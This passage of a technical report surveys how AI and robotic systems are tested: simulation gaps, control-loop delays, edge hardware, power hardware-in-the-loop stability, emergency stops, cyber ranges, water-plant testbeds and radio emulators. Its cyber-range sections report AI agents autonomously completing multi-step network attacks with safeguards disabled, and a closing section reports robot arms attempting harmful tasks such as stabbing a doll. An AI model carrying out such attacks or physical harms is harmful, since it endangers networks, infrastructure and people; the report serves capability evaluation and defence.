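| Neural network, hard course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, hard course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Neural network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In full simulation, the network failed the hard course, which it could drive in reality, but succeeded in a room where the real car left the track every time. Using a real car corrected large errors in the simulated motion, such as a test in which the simulated car travelled 30% too far. But the network still failed every run on the hard course until it received real camera images, so the rendered images were the main problem. The network had learned only from real images, which probably made rendered ones harder for it.

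The modular system's failures also came from perception. When Lambertenghi and colleagues gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality. The study used a toy-sized car and few runs. All the driving software ran on a workstation, even in the real tests, so the study provides no evidence about timing on an onboard computer.

### Delays and missed deadlines

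An arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 2 centimetres during a 40-millisecond delay and 10 centimetres during a 200-millisecond delay. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) divides the total delay into sensing, processing the measurements, running the policy, communication and motor response. A rig with a real computer and simulated motors measures only some of these delays.

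*Do Inference Optimisations Survive the Closed Loop?* (2026) describes a rig that measures a policy's delay separately from the delay in communicating with it. A PC runs the simulator, and a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots, runs a policy called SmolVLA. The researchers time the policy on the Jetson and the full round trip from the PC, and the difference is the time spent on transport and request handling. Such measurements show whether an optimisation is worthwhile. If one part of a policy takes 30 milliseconds of a 200-millisecond round trip, doubling its speed saves only 15 milliseconds.

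A loop can regularly miss deadlines even when its average delay looks safe. A 100 Hz loop has ten milliseconds per cycle. If 99 cycles take five milliseconds and one takes 25, the mean is 5.2 milliseconds, but the loop misses 1% of its deadlines, which is about one every second, or nearly 29,000 over an eight-hour shift. The distribution of the misses also matters. If ten occur in a row every ten seconds, the rate is still 1%, but the arm moves on an old command for a tenth of a second and covers five centimetres.

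For this reason, *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation* (2026) bases its speed limit on the slowest cycle. The paper replaces a slow optimising controller for a pendulum with a neural network that imitates it. On a laptop processor, the network took 4.8 milliseconds on average, which would allow about 207 updates per second. Its slowest cycle took 10.6 milliseconds, so the reliable rate was about 95 updates per second. The original controller ran at 1.4 updates per second.

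The slowest cycle measured in a test may not be the slowest that can occur. In *VLA-Corrector* (2026), a real robot arm had 100 milliseconds for each action, and software that monitored its policy met the deadline in all 500 measured steps. If the steps were independent, the true miss rate could still be as high as 0.6%, with 95% confidence, or about one miss every 17 seconds at ten actions per second.

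Testers also need to know what the system does after it misses a deadline. The small racing car in *Trajectory Planning and Control near the Limits* (2026) runs its software 150 times per second on a Jetson Orin Nano. On the rare occasions when a cycle overruns, the car keeps the last command, and after ten milliseconds it abandons that cycle and starts the next. The paper's conclusion that the software meets its real-time constraints rests on the mean computing time. The car tolerates occasional late results, so it is not a hard real-time system, in which every deadline must be met.

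The delay a system can tolerate depends on its task, and researchers can measure it by adding delay deliberately. In *Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots* (2026), a simulated robot completed about 88% of tasks with moving objects at up to five times the basic decision delay, 52% at ten times and 28% at twenty times. *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) reports a much more gradual decline. The researchers delayed the camera images in the vehicle's digital twin by up to 300 milliseconds, eleven times the delay they had measured on its link. On the most sensitive route, the average distance from the intended path grew from 2.5 centimetres to 11 or 12, but the vehicle never left any of the four routes.

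A much shorter delay can matter to a drone. *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025) trained a policy in simulation to land a shape-changing drone on its wheels. The policy transferred to the real drone only after the researchers modelled how the motors respond and added a 20-millisecond delay to the policy's observations during training, to represent communication between the onboard computers. They needed both changes, so the result doesn't show how much of the problem came from the delay.

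### Limits of small computers

Developers often test policies on powerful desktop graphics cards, but robots usually carry smaller computers with less power and cooling. *rMuscle* (2026) ran three robot policies on an NVIDIA RTX 4090 desktop card and on a Jetson Thor, one of the more powerful robot computers, using its own method to speed them up:

| Policy | Desktop card, decisions per second | Jetson Thor, decisions per second |
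|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.6 | 51.0 | 17.5 |
| X-VLA | 35.7 | 19.7 |
| π0.5 | 28.1 | 13.4 |

All three policies were slower on the Jetson, the robot's computer, and their order changed. GR00T N1.6 was the fastest on the desktop, but X-VLA was faster than it on the Jetson, so a developer who chose by desktop speed would have picked a slower policy for the robot.

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can fetch data, explains much of this. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) estimates the shortest possible inference time as

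T = Σ max(F / C, B / M),

where the sum runs over the blocks of the model. F is the number of calculations in a block and C the number the processor can do per second. B is the amount of data the block moves and M the memory bandwidth. Each block takes at least the longer of the two times. By the paper's figures, the Jetson Thor can do slightly more calculations per second than the desktop card in the study, but it has less than a sixth of the memory bandwidth. Its minimum time is 340 milliseconds, against 108 for the desktop card.

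The rover study tested its policy only on the desktop card, where one inference took 225 milliseconds, about twice the theoretical minimum. If the Jetson exceeded its own minimum by the same factor, one inference would take about 0.7 seconds, but only a test on the board can show whether it does.

A policy must also fit in memory. *SPAR* (2026) removed parts of π0.5 to run it on an older Jetson, the AGX Orin. This cut its memory use from 7.1 to 2.6 gibibytes and its delay from 295 to 149 milliseconds. However, the smaller network is a different policy, so the original's test results do not apply to it. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) describes a much smaller network that balances a pole on a cart, takes up about two kilobytes of storage and responds in 81 microseconds.

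The usual software for running neural networks is sometimes unsuitable for real-time control. *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026) describes putting networks into the control system of MAST-U, a British fusion experiment. The ordinary interface had long and irregular inference times, and the researchers could not stop it from requesting memory during operation, which can cause unpredictable pauses. They switched to software for microcontrollers. It cannot calculate derivatives automatically, so they also had to change how they obtained the derivatives that the control system needs. A test of the original software would not have covered this new code.

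Overheating can take longer to appear than a typical test lasts. In *Seeing at the Edge* (2026), a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, ran a model that interprets images. After 14 to 17 minutes its main processor got hot enough to slow itself down, which a five-minute test would have missed, and the model eventually lost about 24% of its speed. A Jetson in the same study levelled off at 65 °C or below, and the Pi kept its full speed when a separate neural processor ran the model. Testing on a cool bench can also overstate performance if the robot's computer will sit in a sealed case next to warm motors.

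Engineers often store a network's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. This is called quantisation, and it introduces rounding errors. An eight-bit number has 256 possible values, so if one such number covers a joint's full turn, neighbouring values are 1.4 degrees apart. That step moves the end of an 80-centimetre arm by about two centimetres.

Some parts of a neural network tolerate rounding better than others. *Lite VLA* (2025) ran a robot policy on a Raspberry Pi 4, where one pass took about 18 minutes at full precision. Rounding most of the network's weights to four bits each cut this to about two minutes, still far too slow for real-time control. Rounding the final part as well, which produces the output, made the results unstable or meaningless, so the researchers left that part at full precision.

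Rounding can also have benefits that offset the errors it introduces. In *Control of Microrobots with Reinforcement Learning under On-Device Compute Constraints* (2025), an eight-bit walking policy was a quarter of the original size and could update ten times as often. The more frequent corrections helped limit the effect of the rounding errors. The researchers ran the policy on a larger walking robot because they had not yet built the microrobot, and they stress that this doesn't validate transfer to the microrobot.

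Other software on the same chip can make a fast controller miss its deadlines. *Selective ROM Weight Storage* simulated a chip that ran a language model alongside a small motor controller. The controller missed 74% of its deadlines because it had to wait for the language model's long calculations. Faster memory alone reduced this to 72%. The misses stopped when the researchers also let the controller interrupt those calculations and shortened the language model's decisions to a single pass. Testing the controller alone on the chip would not have revealed the problem.

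### When the rig itself becomes unstable

A rig with powered equipment has to pass real voltage and current between the simulated and physical halves, and this link can become unstable even if both halves work properly on their own. For example, testers might want to know how an electric heater behaves on a weak grid. The simulator calculates the voltage at the heater's terminals, an amplifier applies it to the heater, and a sensor sends the measured current back to the simulator. Engineers call this arrangement the ideal transformer interface.

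Let R_S be the resistance of the simulated grid and R_H that of the heater. If the applied voltage is too high by a small error e, the heater draws an extra current of e / R_H. The simulator then calculates an extra voltage drop in the grid and lowers the next voltage too far. The new error is

e_next = −(R_S / R_H) × e.

If R_S is half of R_H, an error of 10 volts becomes −5, then 2.5, and dies out. If R_S is one and a half times R_H, the error becomes −15, then 22.5, and keeps growing until the equipment shuts down or breaks. The loop is therefore stable only if R_S / R_H is less than 1. A real grid connected directly to the heater would be stable at any ratio. The oscillation grows only because each half of the rig responds to a slightly outdated value from the other.

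Most circuits also have inductance, which opposes rapid changes in current. Engineers therefore compare impedances, which combine resistance with the effect of inductance and depend on frequency. The loop is certain to be stable if the simulated impedance is smaller than the device's at every frequency.

Eid, Meagher and colleagues (2025), in *Power Hardware-in-the-loop Interfacing via H∞ Model Matching*, tested this with real heaters on a simulated household supply. They varied the short-circuit ratio, which measures how strong a grid is relative to its load. The ideal transformer interface was stable at a ratio of 5, where the simulated grid's impedance is roughly a fifth of the heaters', but unstable at a ratio of 1, where the two are about equal. An interface they designed from models of both the simulation and the hardware remained stable from 0.1 to 200, although they had not designed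 it for such a wide range and could not formally attribute this stability to the method.

Real amplifiers shift the stability limit. *Stability Analysis of Power Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulations* used a 28.6-ohm load, so the simple theory predicts instability above 28.6 ohms of simulated resistance. With one amplifier, the rig remained stable up to about 47 to 50 ohms because the amplifier's slow response damped fast oscillations. Filtering the current signal raised the limit to about 75 ohms but also delayed the signal. In a later test with a household load, the rig was stable, but current and voltage in the simulated grid were so far out of step that a purely resistive load no longer looked resistive.

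Another remedy is to predict the device's response before the measurement arrives. Braun, Mader and colleagues (2025), in *Improvement of Positive and Negative Feedback Power Hardware-in-the-Loop Interfaces*, did this on a rig that sends current to the device and measures voltage, which inverts the impedance ratio. Prediction raised the ratio at which the rig became unstable from 1.1 to 2.96. However, the predictor needs a model of the device, so part of the rig's behaviour depends on an estimate of what is being tested.

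A stable link can still damage equipment if the simulator makes a numerical error. Braun, Früh and colleagues (2026), in *Analytical Design of a Numerical Stabilizer*, opened a simulated switch in a circuit whose voltage should have settled at 79.3 volts. The solver's method for calculating inductance produced a false oscillation, and the amplifier applied a peak of 356.5 volts to the real hardware. In an ordinary simulation, this spike would have appeared only on a graph. The researchers reduced the spike by adding a damping resistor to the simulated circuit, and derived a formula for choosing the resistor based on a maximum safe voltage. For a limit of 400 volts with a 10% safety margin, the measured peak was 360 volts.

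A tester who sees a learned motor controller oscillate on a powered rig should first rule out the rig, for example by replacing the controller with a simple one whose behaviour is known. If the oscillation continues, the learned controller is probably not the cause.

### An independent emergency stop

On a powered rig, a late message can move a real motor, so the rig needs an emergency stop that still works if the controller fails.

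Singh and colleagues want the emergency stop to work independently of the learned controller, because a stop button that sends a message to the controller's computer can act too late or not at all. If 200 messages are waiting and each takes five milliseconds to process, the computer reads the stop command after one second. At 0.5 metres per second, the arm moves 50 centimetres in that time. If the computer has frozen, it never reads the command. Giving stop messages priority helps with a long queue but not with a crash. A second program on the same computer could fail too, because it shares the same power supply and operating system.

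The button can open a safety relay that cuts power to the motors and applies mechanical brakes to keep the unpowered arm from falling. A separate timer can trigger the same relay if the controller stops sending a regular signal. In systems that keep their last command after a missed deadline, a frozen computer would otherwise leave the arm moving indefinitely.

The stop path needs its own test. Singh and colleagues recommend injecting outdated commands and delays, recording how the relay responds, and checking that the system cannot silently regain control when it recovers. For example, testers could freeze the controller while the arm is moving, press the button and measure the time until the motors lose power. They would then restart the computer and confirm that it doesn't carry out the commands still in the queue.

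### A real controller with a simulated plant

Real equipment on the bench can make HiL tests look more convincing than they are. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) warns that a simulator more forgiving than reality creates false confidence, and connecting real hardware to the simulator doesn't remove this problem. If the model of the arm has too little momentum or too much friction in its brakes, the simulated arm will stop too soon, even if the rig reproduces the controller's timing accurately.

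Suppose the controller on the bench orders a stop 12 milliseconds after a simulated hand enters the arm's path, and the simulated arm stops after eight centimetres. The test has measured the real controller's response time, but the simulation only calculated the stopping distance, which has to be checked by stopping a real arm.

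## Cyber ranges, industrial testbeds and emulated radio networks

In the rigs described so far, the network matters mainly as a source of delay. But an attacker could also reach the warehouse robot through its network, and a metal shelf could block its radio link. Testers study such problems in environments built to test the network itself. In a cyber range, they stage attacks and defences. An industrial testbed connects a network to machinery, so that testers can trace a fault or an attack to its physical effects. A radio channel emulator connects real radios and alters the signals between them to simulate their passage through the air.

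### Building a cyber range

Mahmoud Ghanem helps design cyber ranges at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). His *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025) describes powerful servers that each run many virtual machines. Each virtual machine acts as a host, meaning a computer on the network, such as an office laptop or a file server. Virtual machines can run Windows and other operating systems, whereas the containers in simpler tests mostly run Linux. Virtual machines also let the designers install outdated, vulnerable software safely.

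The designers then choose the topology, or which hosts can contact each other, and put firewalls between sections of the network. They spread information across machines as it would be in a real company, so a document on one machine may explain how another part of the network is organised. Ghanem notes that tools which assemble ranges automatically from stock parts have trouble making this information coherent.

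A range may also include scripted users, which are programs that log in, send email and open files on a schedule. They matter most when testers evaluate a defence. If an alarm goes off whenever anyone copies a file, and an attacker copies 40 files on a network with no other users, all 40 alarms are correct. Adding 200 scripted users who each copy 50 files a day makes the same rule useless, because it now produces 10,000 false alarms a day.

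Defenders can be people or software that investigate alarms, disconnect machines and close accounts. The range also needs logs of traffic, logins and commands, with synchronized clocks, so that testers can reconstruct the sequence of events. Ghanem points out that an AI attacker's logs also show defenders what to look for on a real network.

Capture-the-flag challenges, the hidden-string puzzles described earlier, are much narrower than cyber ranges. According to Ghanem, they usually have at most a handful of containers, all of which can reach each other, and few false leads. In a range, an agent has to explore, abandon routes that lead nowhere and use what it learned on one machine to make progress on another. Its goal can be to cause an effect, such as moving data out of the network or changing the state of an industrial controller.

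A range with more steps is harder even if each step is no more difficult. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't retry would complete a 32-step chain 19% of the time. Agents can retry, so a range largely measures how well they recover from mistakes.

Suitable ranges are scarce. Ghanem says that most existing ones train people and restrict what an attacker can try, and that engineers who could build better ones are busy defending real networks.

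### From partial attacks to complete ones

The AI Security Institute's first two ranges were The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and Cooling Tower, a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. The corporate range has about 20 hosts in four sections, according to the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Both ranges start after the attacker has gained access to the network.

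The AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed in the corporate scenario rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Increasing the budget takes money but no expertise, so a range score means little unless the token budget is reported with it. In the industrial scenario, the more recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past the third.

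The best corporate run completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. But the institute estimated that those steps would take a human expert about 6 hours out of 14 for the whole attack, or 43%. The later steps were therefore slower on average, and a count of steps exaggerates how far the agent got. (The institute's later publications put the whole attack at about 20 hours.)

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the corporate range. It failed the industrial one, but the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections. The failure is therefore little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model finished both ranges later that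 spring. This was the first completion of the industrial range.

| Results published | Range | Model | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to February 2026 | Corporate and industrial | Seven models | None |
| April 2026 | Corporate | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Industrial | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| Spring 2026 | Corporate | Newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Spring 2026 | Industrial | Newer Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
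| Spring 2026 | Corporate | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten runs can show that a model is able to complete a range, but they are too few to measure its success rate precisely. If a model succeeds in three of ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 7% to 65%. The rise from three successes to six on the corporate range could easily be due to chance. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges from another group, also found that results varied a lot between runs.

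An incomplete run is harder to interpret. The openly released model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the corporate range and then stalled. The AI Security Institute notes that such a result does not show whether a model lacked the technical skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. Starting a new run from the results of step 11 would help distinguish between these explanations.

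### Zero Energy

The designers of the first two ranges planted weaknesses in them, so a model that finished one had found a route someone knew was there. The AI Security Institute built Zero Energy to test models without planted weaknesses. It simulates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network with a security-reviewed design and no intentional route to compromise. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the network and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design.

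Building and securing the range took five months, and the AI Security Institute expected it to stay difficult for some time. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, never solved it, but might have with more time or a larger budget. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the models worked without human help and found routes through the range that nobody had built into it. They formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

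With twelve successes in twelve attempts, the true success rate under the same conditions could still be as low as 78%, at 95% confidence. But the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to be due to chance, and because all three models faced the same network, the comparison is cleaner than one between ranges. The institute cannot say exactly how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

When two models solve a range every time, their results differ only in time and cost. Constantin gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The widely reported figures of 5 hours 18 minutes and $50 are from GPT-6.2 Astra's best run.

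Several conditions limit how far the results apply to a real company. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or restrict help with hacking, so the results show the models' capabilities, not how much the public versions would help a user. The network had automated security controls, but nobody was watching for the attack or responding to it. It also had no cloud systems or real users and was smaller than most corporate networks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the smaller size gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search.

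A configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had planned. They had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold in the network. In the next version of the range, the institute plans to start some runs outside the network and others from a foothold inside it, so that it can measure the two stages separately.

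AISI considers the results evidence for OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest risk level. One criterion for this rating is that a model can devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target from only a high-level goal. The new routes and hardened design fit this criterion well, but the attacks were less clearly end-to-end because the head start removed some of the work of getting in.

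The institute kept internet access off throughout the Zero Energy runs, unlike in the July tests that led to AISI's incident report.

### Adding defenders

An attacker in a cyber range without defenders doesn't need to avoid detection. The AI Security Institute says its earlier ranges imposed no penalty for actions that would set off alarms, so it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. In *AgentCyberRange*, agents changed their methods to get past some of the protection on individual machines, but they still left warning signs.

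*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) measures the effect of a defender that responds. In its static ranges, AI attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time. It then adds AI agents as defenders. On a range modelled on a military intelligence network, a defender based on Claude Opus 4.6 kept the attacker from taking any of the 15 hosts during a 48-minute test. On a corporate range, it tripled the time to compromise and cut the number of compromised hosts by 45%, but did not stop the attack.

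Two scenarios are too few for a general estimate, and attackers and defenders have both changed since then. The result might have been different with a stronger attacker, or with a stronger defender that could hold the corporate network. The experiment shows that attack success in an undefended range can be a poor guide to success in a defended one. The monitoring system also had a decisive influence on the contest, so testers need to describe it as carefully as they describe the models.

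### Industrial ranges with simulated machinery

In industrial networks, the damage that matters happens outside the computers. A factory or water works uses programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small, rugged computers that read sensors and operate pumps, valves and motors. Ghanem suggests emulating a PLC in a range to see whether an agent can affect it. This can provide evidence that an attacker could change a controller's output, but Singh and colleagues argue that a cyber range can't support claims about physical safety unless it links the cyberattack to its physical consequences.

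Suppose an agent in a range keeps a water tank's inlet valve open. A range that scores the valve's state records a success at once, but a real tank takes time to fill. If the tank has a floor area of two square metres and water flows in at three cubic metres an hour, the level rises 1.5 metres an hour, so a tank with 60 centimetres left at the top would overflow after 24 minutes. Before then, an operator might notice, or a mechanical float switch might shut off the water whatever the controller's output. To estimate the danger, the range has to model the flow, the operator and the switch, and someone has to check each model against the real plant.

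Some ranges include real controllers. For an exercise run by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, built an environment with 100 virtual machines and nearly 70 physical industrial devices, including PLCs and operator workstations. Teams had to keep a power generation system running. Using real PLCs avoids the risk that emulated ones respond incorrectly, but if the generator is simulated, the exercise provides no evidence about how a real generator would behave.

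A model of a plant can still help defenders rehearse known attacks even if it can't predict exactly how much damage they would do. Anthropic reports that, at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an agent based on Claude reconstructed attacks against a cyber-physical model of a water-treatment plant. The laboratory estimated that the reconstruction took three hours instead of several weeks.

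AI can also be the system that needs protection. The Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) announces Mjölnir, a US testbed for AI models that support energy operations, planning and grid management. An attack on such a model could cause harm by making it give an operator bad advice, so tests need a realistic grid and operator as well as a realistic network.

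### SWaT, a working water plant

The Secure Water Treatment testbed, or SWaT, replaces the simulated machinery with a small working plant. The Singapore University of Technology and Design opened it in 2015, and it can produce about 19 litres of filtered water a minute. The plant has six stages, each with its own controller:

1. Pumps bring in raw water and store it in a tank.
2. The plant adds chemicals to adjust the water's quality.
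3. Fine membranes filter out small particles.
4. Ultraviolet light removes chlorine.
5. Reverse osmosis pushes the water through a much finer membrane, which removes dissolved salts.
6. The plant stores the clean water and uses some of it to wash the membranes of stage three.

A disturbance can spread through these stages. If the first tank's level sensor gives a false reading, its controller may stop the supply, and the filters downstream later run short of water. The real pumps, pipes and tanks determine the delay, so nobody has to model them.

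Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2016), in *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment Systems*, ran the plant continuously for 11 days, beginning with empty tanks. The plant operated normally for seven days, and the researchers carried out 36 attacks over the other four, most of them on a single point in a single stage. They recorded 51 sensors and actuators once a second, along with network traffic. Other researchers have since used the data to develop AI detectors. A typical detector learns from the seven normal days how the signals usually move together, and raises an alarm when that pattern changes.

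However, the recording is open-loop. If a detector raises an alarm ten seconds into an attack, no operator closes a valve, and the water level continues as recorded. To measure whether an alarm prevents harm, testers have to connect the detector to the live plant. They then have to choose attacks that the plant and the people around it will survive, so they can't test the most destructive ones.

A detector trained on SWaT has to be retrained for another plant, because the sensors and normal behaviour differ. Even after retraining, the same method may do much worse. Deng and Hooi (2021), in *Graph Neural Network-Based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series*, trained a detector separately on SWaT and on WADI, a water-distribution testbed at the same university. It flagged about 68% of the attack time in SWaT but only 40% in WADI, with few false alarms in either. WADI has more than twice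 as many sensors and actuators, and its attacks are different, so the cause of the gap is unclear. But a developer who had tested only on SWaT would have expected far better results on WADI.

Some published scores are also too high because of how researchers calculate them. Under a common rule called point adjustment, a detector that raises an alarm at any moment during an attack gets credit for the whole attack. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) showed that random alarms can score very well under this rule.

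Suppose every attack lasts ten minutes, attacks fill 12% of the recording, and a detector raises alarms at random in 1% of all seconds. The chance of at least one alarm during an attack is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 99.8%, so the rule counts almost all the attack time as detected. False alarms take up 1% of the remaining 88%, or 0.88% of the recording, so 93% of the time counted as an alarm (12 / 12.88) appears correct. The usual combined score, F1, is then about 0.96 out of 1, even though the detector uses no data from the plant. A fairer test would measure how many attacks a detector caught, how quickly it caught them, and how many false alarms an operator would receive per day.

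### Joining a network simulator to a plant simulator

Most organisations cannot attack a working plant, so they connect a simulated network to a simulated plant, a method called co-simulation. Singh and colleagues include HELICS and mosaik, which coordinate such simulators, among their representative platforms.

A network simulator jumps from one event to the next, such as the arrival of a message, while a plant simulator typically advances in equal time steps. A coordinator passes data between them and controls how far each may advance in simulated time. Mistakes in this coordination can produce failures that would never happen in the real system, or hide ones that would.

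Suppose the warehouse robot's arm moves at 0.5 metres per second, and its simulator advances in steps of 100 milliseconds and reads messages only at the start of each step. If a stop message arrives at 1.005 seconds, the arm keeps moving until 1.100 seconds and travels 4.75 centimetres too far. The test may record a collision that a real arm would have avoided.

The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose the network simulator has run ahead to 1.100 seconds while the arm's simulator is still at 1.000, and the message arrives at 1.095. If the coordinator delivers the message immediately, the arm stops 95 milliseconds too early, which hides 4.75 centimetres of movement and perhaps a collision.

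The order of messages can matter as much as their timing. If a "resume" command arrives at 2.04 seconds and a "stop" at 2.06, the arm should end up still. Because both fall within the same step, a coordinator could pass them on in the wrong order and leave the arm moving. When two messages have the same time stamp, there is no single correct order, so testers should run both.

The cyber range and the plant simulator can also run at different speeds. A cyber range that runs real software operates in real time, but a detailed plant simulator may be slower. If the simulated plant advances only 0.8 seconds for every real second, a real network delay of 200 milliseconds lasts only 160 milliseconds in the plant. The arm then moves eight centimetres on its old command instead of ten, and nothing unusual appears in the network logs.

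A safe rule is to let each simulator advance only to a time before which no other simulator can send it anything new. If simulator j has reached time t_j, and its messages need at least d_j to arrive, the limit is

t_limit = min (t_j + d_j),

where the minimum covers all the other simulators. With the network at 1.000 seconds and a minimum delay of five milliseconds, the arm's simulator may advance to 1.005 and must then wait. This prevents messages from arriving in a simulator's past, but short delays force the simulators to stop and exchange data often, which makes the test slow.

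Testers can look for timing errors by halving the time step and repeating the run. If a collision appears or disappears, the result depends on how the network and plant are coordinated and may have nothing to do with the system under test. Testers also need to record when the network delivered each message and when the plant used it.

### Radio through a computed channel

A network simulator can calculate whether a radio message arrives late or not at all, but it usually replaces the radio with a formula. A channel emulator uses real radios and computes only what would happen to signals between their antennas. Cables carry each radio's signal into the emulator, which changes it accordingly and passes it to the other radios.

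If x(t) is the transmitted signal, the receiver gets

y(t) = Σ a_k(t) x(t − τ_k) + i(t) + n(t).

Each k is one path the signal takes, such as the direct line or a reflection from a shelf. The delay τ_k grows by about one microsecond for every extra 300 metres of path. The factor a_k describes how much the path weakens the signal and shifts its phase. The last two terms are other transmitters' interference and background noise.

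Fading happens when signals arriving by different paths partly cancel each other. At 2.4 gigahertz, a common Wi-Fi frequency, the wavelength is 12.5 centimetres. If a reflection travels half a wavelength (6.25 centimetres) further than the direct signal and arrives equally strong, the two can cancel almost completely. The robot might lose its connection in one spot and recover it a few centimetres further on. An emulator can replay this fade exactly, so testers can compare two versions of the robot's software under the same radio conditions.

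Colosseum is one of the largest emulators of this kind. The US defence research agency DARPA built it for a competition between intelligent radios, and Northeastern University now runs it. It has 128 programmable radios for experiments, each with two antenna connections (Bonati, Johari and colleagues, *Colosseum*, 2021). The emulator can compute the channel between every pair of the 256 connections, or 65,536 combinations, while real radio software runs in real time. It represents each channel with at most four signal paths, so it has to simplify the many reflections in a warehouse full of metal shelves.

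Villa, Tehrani-Moayyed and colleagues (2024), in *Colosseum as a Digital Twin*, compared the emulator with transmission over the air. They modelled Arena, an indoor testbed with real antennas, and ran the same kinds of experiment on the testbed and the model, including tests of a cellular network and of Wi-Fi devices under deliberate interference. On a scale where 1 is the maximum, the average similarity was 0.987 for throughput (data delivered per second) and 0.982 for signal quality.

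The agreement is strong, but these are the study's highest figures, and they come from an indoor space that the researchers could measure in detail. Similar throughput is also not enough for a control loop. A link that fails for 300 milliseconds once a minute loses only 0.5% of its throughput, but a robot arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 15 centimetres during each failure. For the warehouse robot, testers would need to compare the longest interruptions.

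Researchers also use Colosseum to test learned controllers that manage the network itself. *PandORA* (Tsampazi, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) tested 23 controllers that had learned by trial and error to divide a cellular network's capacity between different kinds of traffic. The tests included fixed and moving users. Which controller did best depended on the traffic and on how often the controller made decisions. In one comparison, more frequent decisions nearly doubled broadband throughput. An emulator suits this work because a bad decision cuts off only test radios, and every controller can face the same sequence of signal fades.

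Because the cables bypass the antennas, an emulator misses some problems that occur over the air unless someone has measured them and added them to the model. For example, the robot's metal arm may block its antenna in certain positions, its motors may create electrical noise, a technician may stand in the signal path, or a neighbour may install new wireless equipment. A channel prepared in advance also may not respond to what the robot does. A robot that stops when it loses its connection would stay in the dead spot in reality, but a fixed recording keeps playing as if the robot were still moving, so the connection returns.

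Testers can partly deal with this by driving the robot through the real warehouse, recording the radio channel and replaying it in the emulator. The replay will include the dead spots on that route, but not those on routes the robot takes only when its connection fails.

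## Real machines in laboratories and on test tracks

Laboratory and track tests run the whole machine at once, so testers don't have to model each physical effect. In a real aisle, they don't need to model how the warehouse robot's arm blocks its antenna, as they would with a radio emulator. Nor do they need to model glare on the camera lens, the grip of rubber on dusty cardboard or the play in a worn joint. The tests can also reveal effects that nobody thought to model. But each trial can take minutes, and a failure can break something.

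### What stays staged

Testers still control most of the machine's surroundings. They choose the cartons, set the lighting and decide who walks past. A test track has no traffic unless they bring it, and to test in rain they must use sprinklers or wait for a wet day.

Props limit what a test can show. In one task in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024), a robot arm pushes a bowl of fake fruit across a table. The test can show whether the bowl arrives, but not whether real peaches would bruise. *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026) reports experiments with OpenAI and Anthropic models in which the tasks included stabbing a baby doll. A doll lets testers observe a dangerous attempt without hurting anyone, but a model may recognise it as a doll, so the 97% is not an estimate of how often the arms would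 attack a child.

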